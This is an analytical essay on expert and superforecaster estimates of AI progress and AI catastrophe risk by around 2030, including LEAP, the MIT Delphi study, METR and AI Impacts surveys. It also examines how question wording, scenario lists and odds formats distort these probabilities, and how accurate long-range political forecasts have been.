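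The cybercrime forecasts will be easier to check because they refer to the losses that victims report to the FBI, which came to nearly $21 billion in 2025. For 2031, the median expert predicted $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, with a one-in-four chance of at least $93 billion in the rapid case. The predictions for 2026 are $25 billion and $31 billion respectively, so that year's total will be an early test, though a weak one, since losses can also rise for reasons unrelated to AI. Respondents expected much of the increase to come from criminals who use AI to deceive people, which is misuse rather than misalignment.

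The LEAP waves before and after Wave 9 deal with other subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers Wave 8, which was about when AI might match people's general abilities. The institute has announced that a wave on the benefits of AI will follow Wave 9.

### Progress and its consequences

Other surveys ask how fast AI will improve and what would follow. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. Respondents gave probabilities to three scenarios for what AI can do by 2030:

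- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can handle half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI is an effective collaborator. It can handle almost all freelance software jobs that would take a person five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people in most cognitive and physical tasks. It can complete years of research in months or even days.

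An ability counted only if AI could do the task as cheaply and reliably as people can today. The scenarios described what AI can do rather than how widely people use it, because regulation or practical difficulties could delay adoption.

The average economist gave a 61.4% chance to moderate or rapid progress, which leaves 38.6% for slow progress. The combined figure is of limited use for estimating risk, because a world with robotaxis and a world where AI outperforms people at nearly everything could carry very different risks. A risk estimate needs a separate probability for rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* gave 23% for that scenario, but the institute later corrected its explanation of what the number meant.

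Karger and colleagues also asked for economic forecasts under each scenario. If AI progress is rapid, the economists expected annual US GDP growth of 3.5% by 2050 and a fall in the share of adults who work or look for work from 62% to 55%. These changes are large, but the American economy has seen comparable ones before. When the question didn't specify a rate of AI progress, the median respondent in every group expected growth of 2.5%, somewhat above the official and private forecasts of about 2%.

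Experts disagreed about these long-run effects mainly because they had different views of what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they had different views of how fast AI will improve. They could therefore agree on the weights of the three scenarios and still disagree about most of what people want to know.

A smaller survey found a similar pattern for disasters. In 2025, METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, and the Forecasting Research Institute questioned eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. They estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration in AI progress, meaning that some two-year period before 2029 would bring as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The survey measured progress by "effective compute", which counts both additional computing power and better algorithms. The median expert gave such an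 acceleration a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%.

The two groups' forecasts were much closer when they assumed that AI would outperform human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, with the experts giving 20.5% and the superforecasters 18%. But they still disagreed widely about whether society would suffer extreme effects, such as a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 or a halving of the world's energy consumption within a year. The experts' median was above 18% for each of the four events in the survey, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. They disagreed even when assuming a threefold or tenfold acceleration. The experts generally took such an acceleration to mean that AI had reached human-level general ability, while many superforecasters thought physical limits and human intervention would prevent the extreme effects.

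The METR survey had only 18 participants, so a few people could have changed these medians considerably, and METR treats the results as suggestive. The experts were not typical AI researchers, since all had experience forecasting AI trends. In LEAP, superforecasters thought a major harm event by 2050 was slightly more likely than experts did, so their scepticism in the METR survey may have more to do with the size and novelty of the events than with AI.

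Earlier, in 2023, the forecasting platform Metaculus tried to combine scenarios with forecasts at a two-day workshop with the Future of Life Institute, which had published an open letter calling for a pause in leading AI development. The two organizations wrote four scenarios for 2030, which differed in how suddenly AI improves, how many actors control it, and whether companies and countries cooperate. Experts identified developments that could lead to each scenario. Teams of experts and professional forecasters then answered questions about the most important developments and about policies that might affect them.

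These numbers are mostly useful as an illustration of the method. About 20 people took part, but only five or six answered each question on average, and Metaculus warns readers not to treat the forecasts as authoritative. For instance, the median chance that more than ten actors would be at the forefront of AI in 2030 was 51% or 68%, depending on AI hardware policy, but one or two people changing their minds could have removed most of that difference. The organisers also defined a "moderate catastrophe" very broadly, as any disaster that prompted a public statement of concern from a senior official, such as a foreign minister, of a permanent member of the UN Security Council.

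One of the teams wrote its scenario as a story in which OpenAI develops GPT-5 in mid-2025, terrorists use a similar model in 2026 to blackmail politicians, and the shock leads to an international treaty that bans the largest training runs. OpenAI did release GPT-5 that summer, but this is hardly evidence for the rest of the story, which depends on much less predictable events.

### Why one expert study gives much higher figures

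*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the expert study from MIT, produced far higher probabilities of catastrophe than LEAP. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, with 272 experts from 37 countries. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, dividing 100 points among five levels of harm from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that organisations and governments would take no further measures against AI risks, and once assuming that they would take pragmatic, cost-effective ones.

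Without further measures, the experts' average probability of catastrophic harm by 2030 was 21.5% from dangerous AI capabilities and 21.0% from weapons and cyberattacks. With pragmatic measures, both fell to about 12%. For misalignment, which the study describes as AI "pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", the average was 9% with these measures. This was eight percentage points lower than without them, which implies about 17%.

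These figures are much higher than LEAP's partly because the study sets a lower threshold for a catastrophe. Damage of $100 billion counts even if no one dies, as does a harm that is hard to measure, such as a total surveillance state. According to the study's data page from MIT FutureTech, experts who could imagine several types of harm had to base their answer on the most severe. The study also reports averages, while LEAP reports medians.

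The threshold probably does not explain the whole gap. LEAP's smaller disaster has the same damage threshold as the catastrophes in the MIT study and a far lower death threshold, so it should be much more likely than most of them. Yet its implied chance of roughly 16% to 25% by 2031 is about the same as the MIT panel's figure for dangerous capabilities alone. The MIT panel therefore seems to have been more pessimistic, although the comparison is imperfect because LEAP's question leaves out harms such as mass surveillance and does not assume that governments take no further measures. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it, and that experts may worry most about the risks they specialise in.

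Readers also cannot add up the probabilities of the 24 risks to get a total. In the case without further measures, 18 of the risks have a probability of at least 10%, and those alone would add up to at least 180%. The categories overlap, so an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong under dangerous capabilities or weapons. Several catastrophes could also have the same cause. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the chance that at least one of the catastrophes would happen, and they warn against inferring it from the separate figures.

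Press coverage can omit the conditions attached to such probabilities. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) put the chance at 20% that AI would acquire dangerous abilities with weapons or do harm on a scale that "could kill millions". The expert panel's figure also covered purely financial disasters and applied only if nobody took further measures. A reader would reasonably think that the panel put the chance of mass deaths at 20%.

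### Scenarios without weights

Many of the best-developed scenarios for the years around 2030 have no probabilities. The British Government Office for Science deliberately assigned none to its five scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* describes another five, each with two endings, and also gives no probabilities. These scenarios differ mainly in whether AI research by AI systems leads to rapid progress, and in whether one actor or many control the most advanced systems. The centre chose them to be thought-provoking and diverse as well as plausible, so the share of bad endings among the ten is not an estimate of risk.

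The centre makes one judgement of probability in words, calling scenarios in which AI causes no disruption "unlikely". Without a number, readers cannot tell whether this means 30% or 3%. Giving weights to the five scenarios afterwards would also be difficult, because one of them, "Plateau", has two very different endings. Progress slows until 2027, when a company makes a final attempt with a very large training run. In one ending, the attempt disappoints and investors lose interest. In the other, it succeeds, and criminals soon use freely available models of similar ability for a wave of cyberattacks. Anyone who gave "Plateau" 30% would have to explain how much of that was for the ending in which progress picks up again.

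Some websites attach percentage ranges to scenarios for 2030 without saying who estimated them or how, and those ranges are not evidence.

### Few forecasts concern alignment itself

The table lists the main published figures.

| Source | Whose estimate | What it is a probability of | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP Wave 9 | Median expert, May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2030, if progress is slow | 0.08% |
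| Same | Same | The same catastrophe, if progress is rapid | 1% |
| Same | Same | Major AI harm event by 2031, given that one occurs | 25% |
| Same | Same | US, UK or EU restricts an AI system's initial release by 2030 | 50% |
| Karger and colleagues | Average economist, published March 2026 | Moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030 | 61.4% |
| METR | Medians of 8 experts and 10 superforecasters, 2025 | Threefold acceleration of AI progress before 2029 | 20% and 8% |
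| Metaculus | Median of a few workshop participants, 2023 | More than ten actors at the forefront of AI in 2030, depending on hardware policy | 51% or 68% |
| Saeri and colleagues | Average of specialists, September–November 2025 | Catastrophic harm from misaligned AI by 2030, without further measures | About 17% |
| Same | Same | The same harm, with pragmatic measures | 9% |

Only the last two rows are specifically about misalignment, and they measure the harm it causes, not how common it is. No row gives the probability that the leading AI systems of 2030 will do what their developers intend. Readers cannot work it out from the other figures, because misalignment doesn't always cause much harm and AI can do great harm for other reasons.

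The MIT study comes closest to a set of weighted alignment outcomes. Its experts spread 100 points over levels of harm from misaligned AI, and these levels form a partition except that the scale omits losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. But an expert could choose "negligible" either because they expected AI systems to be well aligned or because they expected them to be misaligned but under control. Some of the 125 experts who claimed knowledge of this risk expected little harm because they doubted current AI systems could have goals of their own. Others thought developers had already demonstrated deceptive abilities in AI systems but had not widely adopted adequate controls. An average of these answers combines different views of what misalignment is with different estimates of how much damage it will do.

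## How much do wording and the choice of scenarios change the numbers?

Published probabilities differ mainly because they refer to different events. But people also give the same event different probabilities when its wording changes or it appears in a different list of scenarios. Psychologists have studied these effects since the 1970s, mostly with questions unrelated to AI. Similar effects appear in surveys about AI and human extinction. Some of them double an estimate, and in one experiment the estimate changed by a factor of 750,000.

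### Detail makes a story more convincing

Two events can never be more likely to happen together than either one is to happen at all. People often judge otherwise, an error called the conjunction fallacy, and professional forecasters make it too. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations at some point in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The second group's average was higher, at 0.47% compared with 0.14% (both geometric means), even though its scenario required the invasion as well as the suspension.

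The invasion gave the second group a reason for the suspension that the first group may not have thought of. The two figures are inconsistent, but it isn't clear which is further from the truth. The second group may have found the story too convincing, or the first may have overlooked a plausible route to a suspension.

Critics' objection to a more famous puzzle in the same paper has little force against the Istanbul experiment. The puzzle describes Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student, and 85% of 142 undergraduates thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. Critics object that the students may have taken "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who is not a feminist", in which case their answer was reasonable. In the Istanbul experiment, each forecaster saw only one of the two questions, and it would be odd to read "suspension of relations"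 as "suspension without an invasion of Poland".

Something similar happened when AI researchers estimated the risk of extinction. The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, by the Berkeley research group AI Impacts, put each of three versions of the question to a different, randomly chosen set of respondents.

| What would cause extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power | Median | Mean |
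|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause extinction, so the estimates in the second row should not exceed those in the first. The median doubled from 5% to 10%, but this exaggerates the difference, because people tend to give round numbers and a modest shift in opinion can move the median that far. The means differ by about a fifth. The deadline in the third row lowered the mean, as it should. The second row's estimates are probably higher because "inability to control" suggests how the disaster would happen, which a deadline does not.

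Readers are more likely to overestimate the probability of a scenario with many steps, because each added step makes the whole scenario less likely. If each step has a 90% chance given the ones before it, ten steps have a 35% chance of all happening, and eleven have a 31% chance. But if an added step explains how the others fit together, readers may find the story more believable. Someone who finds every step of a scenario like *AI 2027* plausible can easily give the whole too high a probability.

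### Listing the parts raises the total

An outcome also seems more likely when a question lists the ways it could come about. In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler asked Stanford students about the causes of death in the United States. Students who estimated the share of deaths from natural causes gave an average of 58%. Others estimated the same category in three parts and gave 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for all other natural causes, a total of 73%.

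Tversky and Koehler proposed that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description A has some support, written s(A), which is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind when a person reads it. The probability that a person gives to A rather than an alternative B is then

P(A rather than B) = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B))

When a scenario is split into two parts, people usually give the parts more total support than they give the whole, because seeing the parts listed reminds them of things they had forgotten.

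The theory predicts when a set of weights will add up to more than 100%. Suppose a person finds slow, moderate and rapid AI progress equally plausible, with support of 1 for each. When asked only about slow progress, the person compares it with "anything else", which should have support of 2 because it covers the other two scenarios. But the person may think of only enough evidence for 1.5, and so give slow progress a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + 1.5), or 40%. If the same happens with moderate and rapid progress, the three answers add up to 120%. The formula always gives a total of 100% for two possibilities, so the excess can occur only with three or more scenarios.

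In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock describes asking political experts to work through detailed scenarios for the futures of countries, including Quebec's possible secession from Canada. After imagining how each future could come about, the experts raised their probabilities for many of them, and the totals exceeded 1 even though only one of the futures could happen. The effect was stronger among experts who drew on many different ideas than among those who relied on one big theory, although the first group forecast better overall. This may be because people who see merit in many arguments are also more easily convinced by different scenarios.

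Participants in workshops on AI in 2030 may spend a day or two imagining how each scenario could happen. If they then estimate the probabilities one scenario at a time, the exercise itself may have raised every estimate. Making the weights add up to 1 would correct the total, but scenarios that the group discussed at length would probably still get too much weight compared with those it barely mentioned.

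The same effect may appear in AI Impacts' survey. When researchers divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of AI that outperforms people at every task, they gave an average of 9% to the worst, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In three questions about extinction alone, the averages ranged from 14.4% to 19.4%. Nearly all respondents answered both kinds of question, so a difference between groups of people can't explain the gap. "Extremely bad" is if anything the broader description, and respondents to the first question had to assume that very capable AI would exist. Both differences should have raised the first average. However, two of the three extinction questions had the same median as the first question, so the gap comes mostly from people who gave high answers.

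Breaking an outcome into parts can raise or lower its estimated probability. Listing events that could each cause a catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic, a cyberattack on power grids or a loss of control over AI, tends to raise the estimate. Listing conditions that must all hold, as Carlsmith does, tends to lower it. An analyst can therefore change the estimate, perhaps without meaning to, by choosing one kind of list over the other.

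### People drift towards equal shares

The number of scenarios on a list also affects their weights. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, argue that people start by giving every option the same probability, then adjust too little for what they know. Fox and Clemen call the result partition dependence, because the answer depends on how someone divides up the possibilities. They demonstrated it in five studies, with both separate events and ranges of a number. People who knew more about the subject showed less of it, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it too.

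A hypothetical example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 10% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, but always gives an answer halfway between that belief and an equal share for each option. If the options are "rapid" and "not rapid", the equal share is 50% and the forecaster answers 30%. With the same belief, the forecaster would answer about 22% if "rapid" were one of three options, and 15% if it were one of five.

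The person who writes the list can shift the weights in this way without rewording any description. If the outcomes are "people stay in control", "people lose control gradually" and "people lose control suddenly", two of the three are losses of control, so equal shares would put loss of control at 67%. Equal shares would put it at 20% on a list that covers the same possibilities with one entry for loss of control and four for people staying in control. The effect is weaker in people who know the subject well, so it should be especially strong for events that nobody has seen before.

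The answers about AI's long-run effects fit this pattern. The researchers' averages were 23% for extremely good, 29% for good on balance, 21% for neutral, 18% for bad on balance and 9% for extremely bad. Four of the five are within nine percentage points of 20%, which is what an equal split would give each option. Someone who is unsure should also spread their probabilities widely, so this isn't proof. A better test would be to give another group of researchers the same question with only three options.

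In a related experiment, people gave too little probability to causes that were missing from a list. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start, ending with "all other problems". People who saw the full diagram gave 7.8% to that category. For another group, the researchers removed three of the main causes, including faults in the starting and ignition systems. "All other problems" now included those causes and should have risen to 46.8%, but people gave it only 14%. Experienced mechanics also failed to allow for most of what was missing.

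Adding a "something else" scenario to a set of AI futures isn't enough to make the weights trustworthy, because people will probably give it too little weight. The error will be larger if the omitted futures are more important. A forecaster who sees 5% beside "something else" also can't tell whether the group considered unfamiliar futures and found them unlikely, or failed to think of any.

### The LEAP question about slow, moderate and rapid progress

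The best-documented case of wording trouble in an AI survey is the 2025 LEAP question about progress up to 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. When it published the results that November, it announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one, though it hadn't asked for the chance of either.

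Yarrow Bouchard, who had objected that respondents could not choose "none of these", noticed the difference. A blogger known as titotal then raised it with the institute and explained it in a detailed post. The institute had in effect treated three questions as one. Its main text described the probability that progress would be rapid, a footnote described the probability that panelists would choose "rapid", and the survey asked what share of panelists would choose it.

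These questions can have quite different answers. In one of titotal's examples, an expert believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress, and that the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid and a 20% chance if it is not. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or 36%. The expert could report 36% while still believing that rapid progress has a 23% chance.

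The question about shares adds a further complication, because a panelist's best answer can differ from their probability of rapid progress. Suppose a panelist sees a 20% chance of rapid progress, and expects 90% of the panel to vote "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. The institute's scoring rule penalises the square of the error, so the best answer is the expected share, 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, or 26%. If the penalty were the size of the error, the best answer would be 10%, the share the panelist thinks is 80% likely.

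Nor can a reader work backwards from a predicted share to a probability. The 23% that the institute published is consistent with very different beliefs, depending on how the panel would vote in each kind of world:

| Share voting "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share voting "rapid" otherwise | Probability of rapid progress implied by an answer of 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 7.5% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
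| 70% | 5% | 28% |

A panelist might even be certain that progress will be moderate and that 23% of their colleagues will misjudge it. All of this assumes that respondents answered the question as written, and many probably did not. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and did not repeat at the end what respondents were supposed to estimate. David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, said he had misread it. The published average may therefore combine answers to all three questions in unknown proportions.

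The institute's researchers had good reasons for asking about votes. People may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and a vote provides the agreed result needed to score the forecasts. This is the usual argument for a metaprediction. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, added that asking this way separates a panelist's own views from those of the expert panel. A panelist who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still usefully predict how everyone else will vote. Asking about other people's opinions can also make respondents more willing to be honest.

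As titotal replied, a single number can't separate a view about AI from a view about the panel. Someone who gives a 50% chance that the panel will choose "rapid" may think that rapid progress is as likely as not, and that the panel will recognise it if it happens. Another person may give the same answer because they expect the panel to choose at random. The proposed solution was to ask directly for the probability of each scenario, and then ask how the panel would vote. The first answer would show what experts believe, and the second could be scored. This would make a long survey longer, but it would have avoided the dispute.

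By early December 2025 the institute had corrected its report and announcement to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say that the world is closest to the rapid scenario. Karger maintained that the error did not greatly affect the report's five main findings, each of which rested on several pieces of evidence. Titotal accepted that the rest of the report was still valid, but pointed out that few of its 18 questions were about AI progress in general. The 23% is also still the figure people are most likely to quote. It should not be used as a scenario weight, for example in a calculation of total risk.

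The correction did not address Bouchard's further objection that even the slow scenario includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher. Bouchard put the chance of such a world by the end of 2030 well below 0.1%, and Metaculus forecasters at the time expected a reliable household robot only in mid-2032. If even the slowest option describes a lot of progress, respondents may treat that amount as normal and shift all their answers upwards.

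Some panelists took the opposite view, that the slow scenario had already come true. The two sides may have been looking at different parts of the description, which combines software, creative writing, customer service and robots. The probability that every detail comes true is bound to be low because each one is a further condition, but the probability that "slow" is the best match of the three scenarios can still be high. If AI systems wrote software better than the moderate scenario describes but robots couldn't yet unload a dishwasher, each panelist's vote would depend on which ability they considered more important.

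### A vote about opinions

The Forecasting Research Institute had used metapredictions before, in its Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Experts and superforecasters estimated the risks of human extinction and other disasters, and predicted one another's estimates. Some earned bonuses for predicting others' estimates well. The institute wanted to know whether this skill could be an early sign of reliable long-range forecasts. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that participants who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source.

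This may mean that the better-informed forecasters were less worried. A simpler explanation is that people tend to assume others think as they do, so those whose own estimates are close to the group's median have an advantage at guessing it. A forecaster with an unusual but correct view of AI would find the task harder. Predicting a panel's opinion is a good test of knowledge only if the panel will learn the truth, which it might do for AI capabilities in 2030 but cannot do for the probability of extinction.

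### Percentages or odds

The institute also surveyed members of the public for the tournament, and their answers depended heavily on the wording. The median estimate of the probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5% among people who answered with a percentage, and about 1 in 15 million among those who answered in the form "1 in X". The first figure is 750,000 times the second. With a world population of about 8.2 billion, they correspond to about 410 million and 550 expected deaths. A government that took the 5% figure seriously would make preventing extinction one of its highest priorities, but if it believed the lower figure, it might reasonably spend the money on road safety instead.

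The experiment changed the examples as well as the format. The people who answered in odds had also seen examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. In the discussion of the announcement, one reader thought the format was responsible, because people mostly see odds used for lotteries and other very unlikely events, and percentages used for things like elections. Another suspected the examples, and suggested testing which matters more by comparing percentages alongside rare events with odds alongside common ones, such as a coin landing tails.

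It is also unclear how far the result applies to experts. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, was surprised by the size of the effect but expected it to be smaller among the tournament's participants, because the experts already had opinions about these risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The reader who blamed the format replied that even a much smaller effect could be enormous. If asking for odds lowered the experts' estimates by a factor of only 1,000, a 3% risk would become 0.003%. This matters for work that relies on the tournament's numbers, such as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which treats them as the best available estimates of biological catastrophe.

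AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its surveys defends the use of percentages. Researchers in these surveys have repeatedly given a median of about 5% for extinction or something similarly bad. Someone who believes the risk is 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would naturally choose 0% or 1%, and it's hard to see why they would choose 5%. Many researchers also gave 10% or more, and it's unlikely that they all meant a tiny fraction of a percent. The *FAQ* adds that researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of very advanced AI gave similar or slightly higher estimates than those who had thought little about them. If careful thought usually led people to much lower numbers, the researchers who had thought a lot should have given lower estimates.

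The first two arguments are fairly strong. The last is weaker, because people who already fear AI are more likely to spend time thinking about it. AI Impacts is also right that the effect had been seen only once, and that nobody knows which format gives more accurate answers. The lightning example might correct people's sense of scale, or it might lead them to assume that a sensible answer has many zeros. Until someone repeats the experiment with AI experts, very small probabilities deserve particular caution, including LEAP's 0.08% for a catastrophe by 2030 under slow progress. A comparison between two small risks is safest when the same people estimated both in the same format.

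### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts' own surveys contain another inconsistency. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Some estimated when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, while others estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both questions were about what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt.

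| When researchers saw a 50% chance that machines could outperform people | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| At every task | 2060 | 2047 |
| At every occupation | 2164 | 2116 |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The forecast date for occupations should then be no later than the date for tasks, yet in 2023 it was 69 years later. The gap also exceeded 60 years in 2016 and 2022, so it isn't a fluke of one sample. Estimates for 2030 differ too. The combined forecast reached 10% in 2027 on the task question but not until 2037 on the occupation question, so the chance by 2030 must be at least 10% for tasks and below 10% for occupations.

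Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap but suggest several possible causes. Only the task question told researchers to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about occupations first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job that would be among the last to be automated, which probably drew their attention to the hardest cases. Some may also have thought of physical work only when they read about occupations, or have answered about adoption despite the instructions. Someone who believes that a job involves more than its separate tasks could consistently give both answers, but only a very strong version of that belief would explain a gap of seven decades.

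The surveys also used two question formats. Half of the respondents received probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and estimated how many years it would take to reach each one. The other half received numbers of years and estimated the probability for each. For machines that can do every task, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years and the second group's within 34, or by roughly 2040 and 2057. The researchers don't know which method is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight. The 2047 date that newspapers and other studies quote depends on that choice.

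## How accurate have experts and analysts been years ahead?

Clear wording makes a forecast easier to score, but it doesn't make the forecast accurate. Researchers have scored many older forecasts about politics, technology and share prices. Some were barely better than guessing, while others were still informative 25 years ahead.

### Politics up to five years ahead

The best-known record comes from Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*, for which 284 experts made roughly 28,000 forecasts in a project lasting almost 20 years. According to Collins's online summary of the book, the experts typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience. For each question they divided 10 points among three outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The outcomes covered every possibility without overlapping, so the task had the same format as dividing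 100% among slow, moderate and rapid AI progress.

Tetlock scored the answers for calibration and discrimination. The experts did barely better than they would have by always giving each outcome a one-third probability, though they did beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates. Knowing a subject well raised people's confidence more than their accuracy. Experts forecasting in their own field were no more accurate than the rest, and neither were those with more years in the job.

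Their style of thinking made more difference. Tetlock called the experts who relied on one big theory "hedgehogs" and those who drew on many ideas "foxes". Foxes had better calibration and better discrimination, partly because they changed their minds more when events surprised them. Tetlock calculated how far each expert should have moved, given the probabilities they had stated earlier. Foxes moved 59% of that distance and hedgehogs 19%. If the right update was from 60% to 30%, a typical fox would drop to about 42% and a typical hedgehog to about 54%. Many experts also remembered giving higher probabilities to what happened than they had, so judging an expert's record requires the original numbers.

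Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) write in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that reviewers often exaggerated how badly these experts did. The experts beat chance, but they struggled to beat well-informed people from other fields and a simple rule that events will happen about as often as they have before. This was true of changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. Accuracy fell as the forecasts reached further ahead, at a rate that depended on the region, the period and the type of event. Most of the questions concerned the next one, three or five years, so the book could not settle whether longer forecasts are futile.

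### Nuclear weapons and borders up to 25 years ahead

Tetlock also asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997 longer-range questions, and by 2022 he and his colleagues could score forecasts made up to 25 years ahead. Each group estimated the probability that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would officially declare itself a nuclear power and back the declaration with a test explosion. The 1997 group also considered 40 possible border changes, through either secession or a shift between neighbours. Fifteen of the 47 participants were specialists in nuclear proliferation, and nine of the 1997 group were specialists in border conflicts.

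Tetlock and colleagues used the yes-or-no version of the Brier score, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives 0.25 to a person who always says 50%. They compared the forecasters with two baselines. One gave every possible change a probability of zero. The other gave each change the rate at which such changes turned out to happen, an unfair advantage because nobody could have known that rate in advance.

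| Question and horizon | Share that happened | "No change" | Actual frequency | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
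| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The nuclear specialists did very well at the longer horizons. In their 25-year forecasts, they gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that became declared nuclear powers and 9% to those that did not. Non-specialists gave 52% and 13%. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006. Judging from the pattern of answers, Tetlock and colleagues think most of the specialists reasoned this way and few non-specialists did.

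The five-year rows are the closest in length to a forecast for 2030, and in those rows the nuclear specialists only matched the baselines. Of the 42 nuclear questions, only the 1997 question about Pakistan had come true within five years, so a rule that predicted no change would almost always have been right. For the same reason, a forecaster who says that nothing terrible will happen with AI by 2030 may score very well without any special knowledge of AI.

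On borders, the forecasters beat both baselines at every horizon, but the specialists did no better than the other forecasters. One explanation is that building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, while nobody has comparably good principles for predicting when a border will move. This fits the results better than the survey's hurried conditions, which Tetlock and colleagues consider, because hurry should have hurt both groups on both subjects. If this explanation is right, AI specialists should have a larger advantage on questions with well-understood causes, such as how much computing power companies can install by a given date, than on questions about how a much more capable system will behave.

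Tetlock and colleagues had also expected specialists to exaggerate the dangers that make their own field important. People who study AI risk have a similar incentive to exaggerate. But when the nuclear specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of joining the nuclear powers, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-specialists. On borders, both groups gave probabilities that were slightly too low on average. So professional interest in a danger did not lead these forecasters to exaggerate it, although they all answered anonymously and had little to gain from a dramatic number.

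Tetlock and colleagues chose these questions to give long-range forecasters a fair chance. Borders and nuclear status change slowly, and researchers have studied the causes for decades. They left out countries such as Iceland, which would have made the task trivial, but still describe the result as coming from easy questions in a placid period of history. A person who knew in 1997 which countries had active weapons programmes and felt threatened already knew much of what mattered in 2022, whereas someone forecasting AI has to allow for systems that nobody has built yet.

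The sample was also very small, and the successes in the nuclear forecasts came from only three countries. Pakistan's tests followed India's in the same year, so even these three events were not independent. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of 10 percentage points. The organisers told them to round to zero if they thought the probability was closer to zero than to 10%, and 65% of all answers were zero. The LEAP experts' 0.08% and 1% for an AI catastrophe by 2030 would both be rounded to zero on that scale, so the study can't show whether anyone can tell such small probabilities apart.

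### How risk grows with time

The study also tested whether people's probabilities for different periods fit together. If an event has the same probability f in each period, and the periods are independent, the probability that it happens at least once in T periods is

1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

A 20% chance in five years therefore becomes 36% in ten years and 67% in 25. Adding the probabilities for each five-year period would give 40% and 100%. The forecasters' answers were closer to the correct formula than to simple addition, but most of those who gave 10% or more for the shortest period raised their probabilities too little for the longer ones. The nuclear specialists came closest to the formula.

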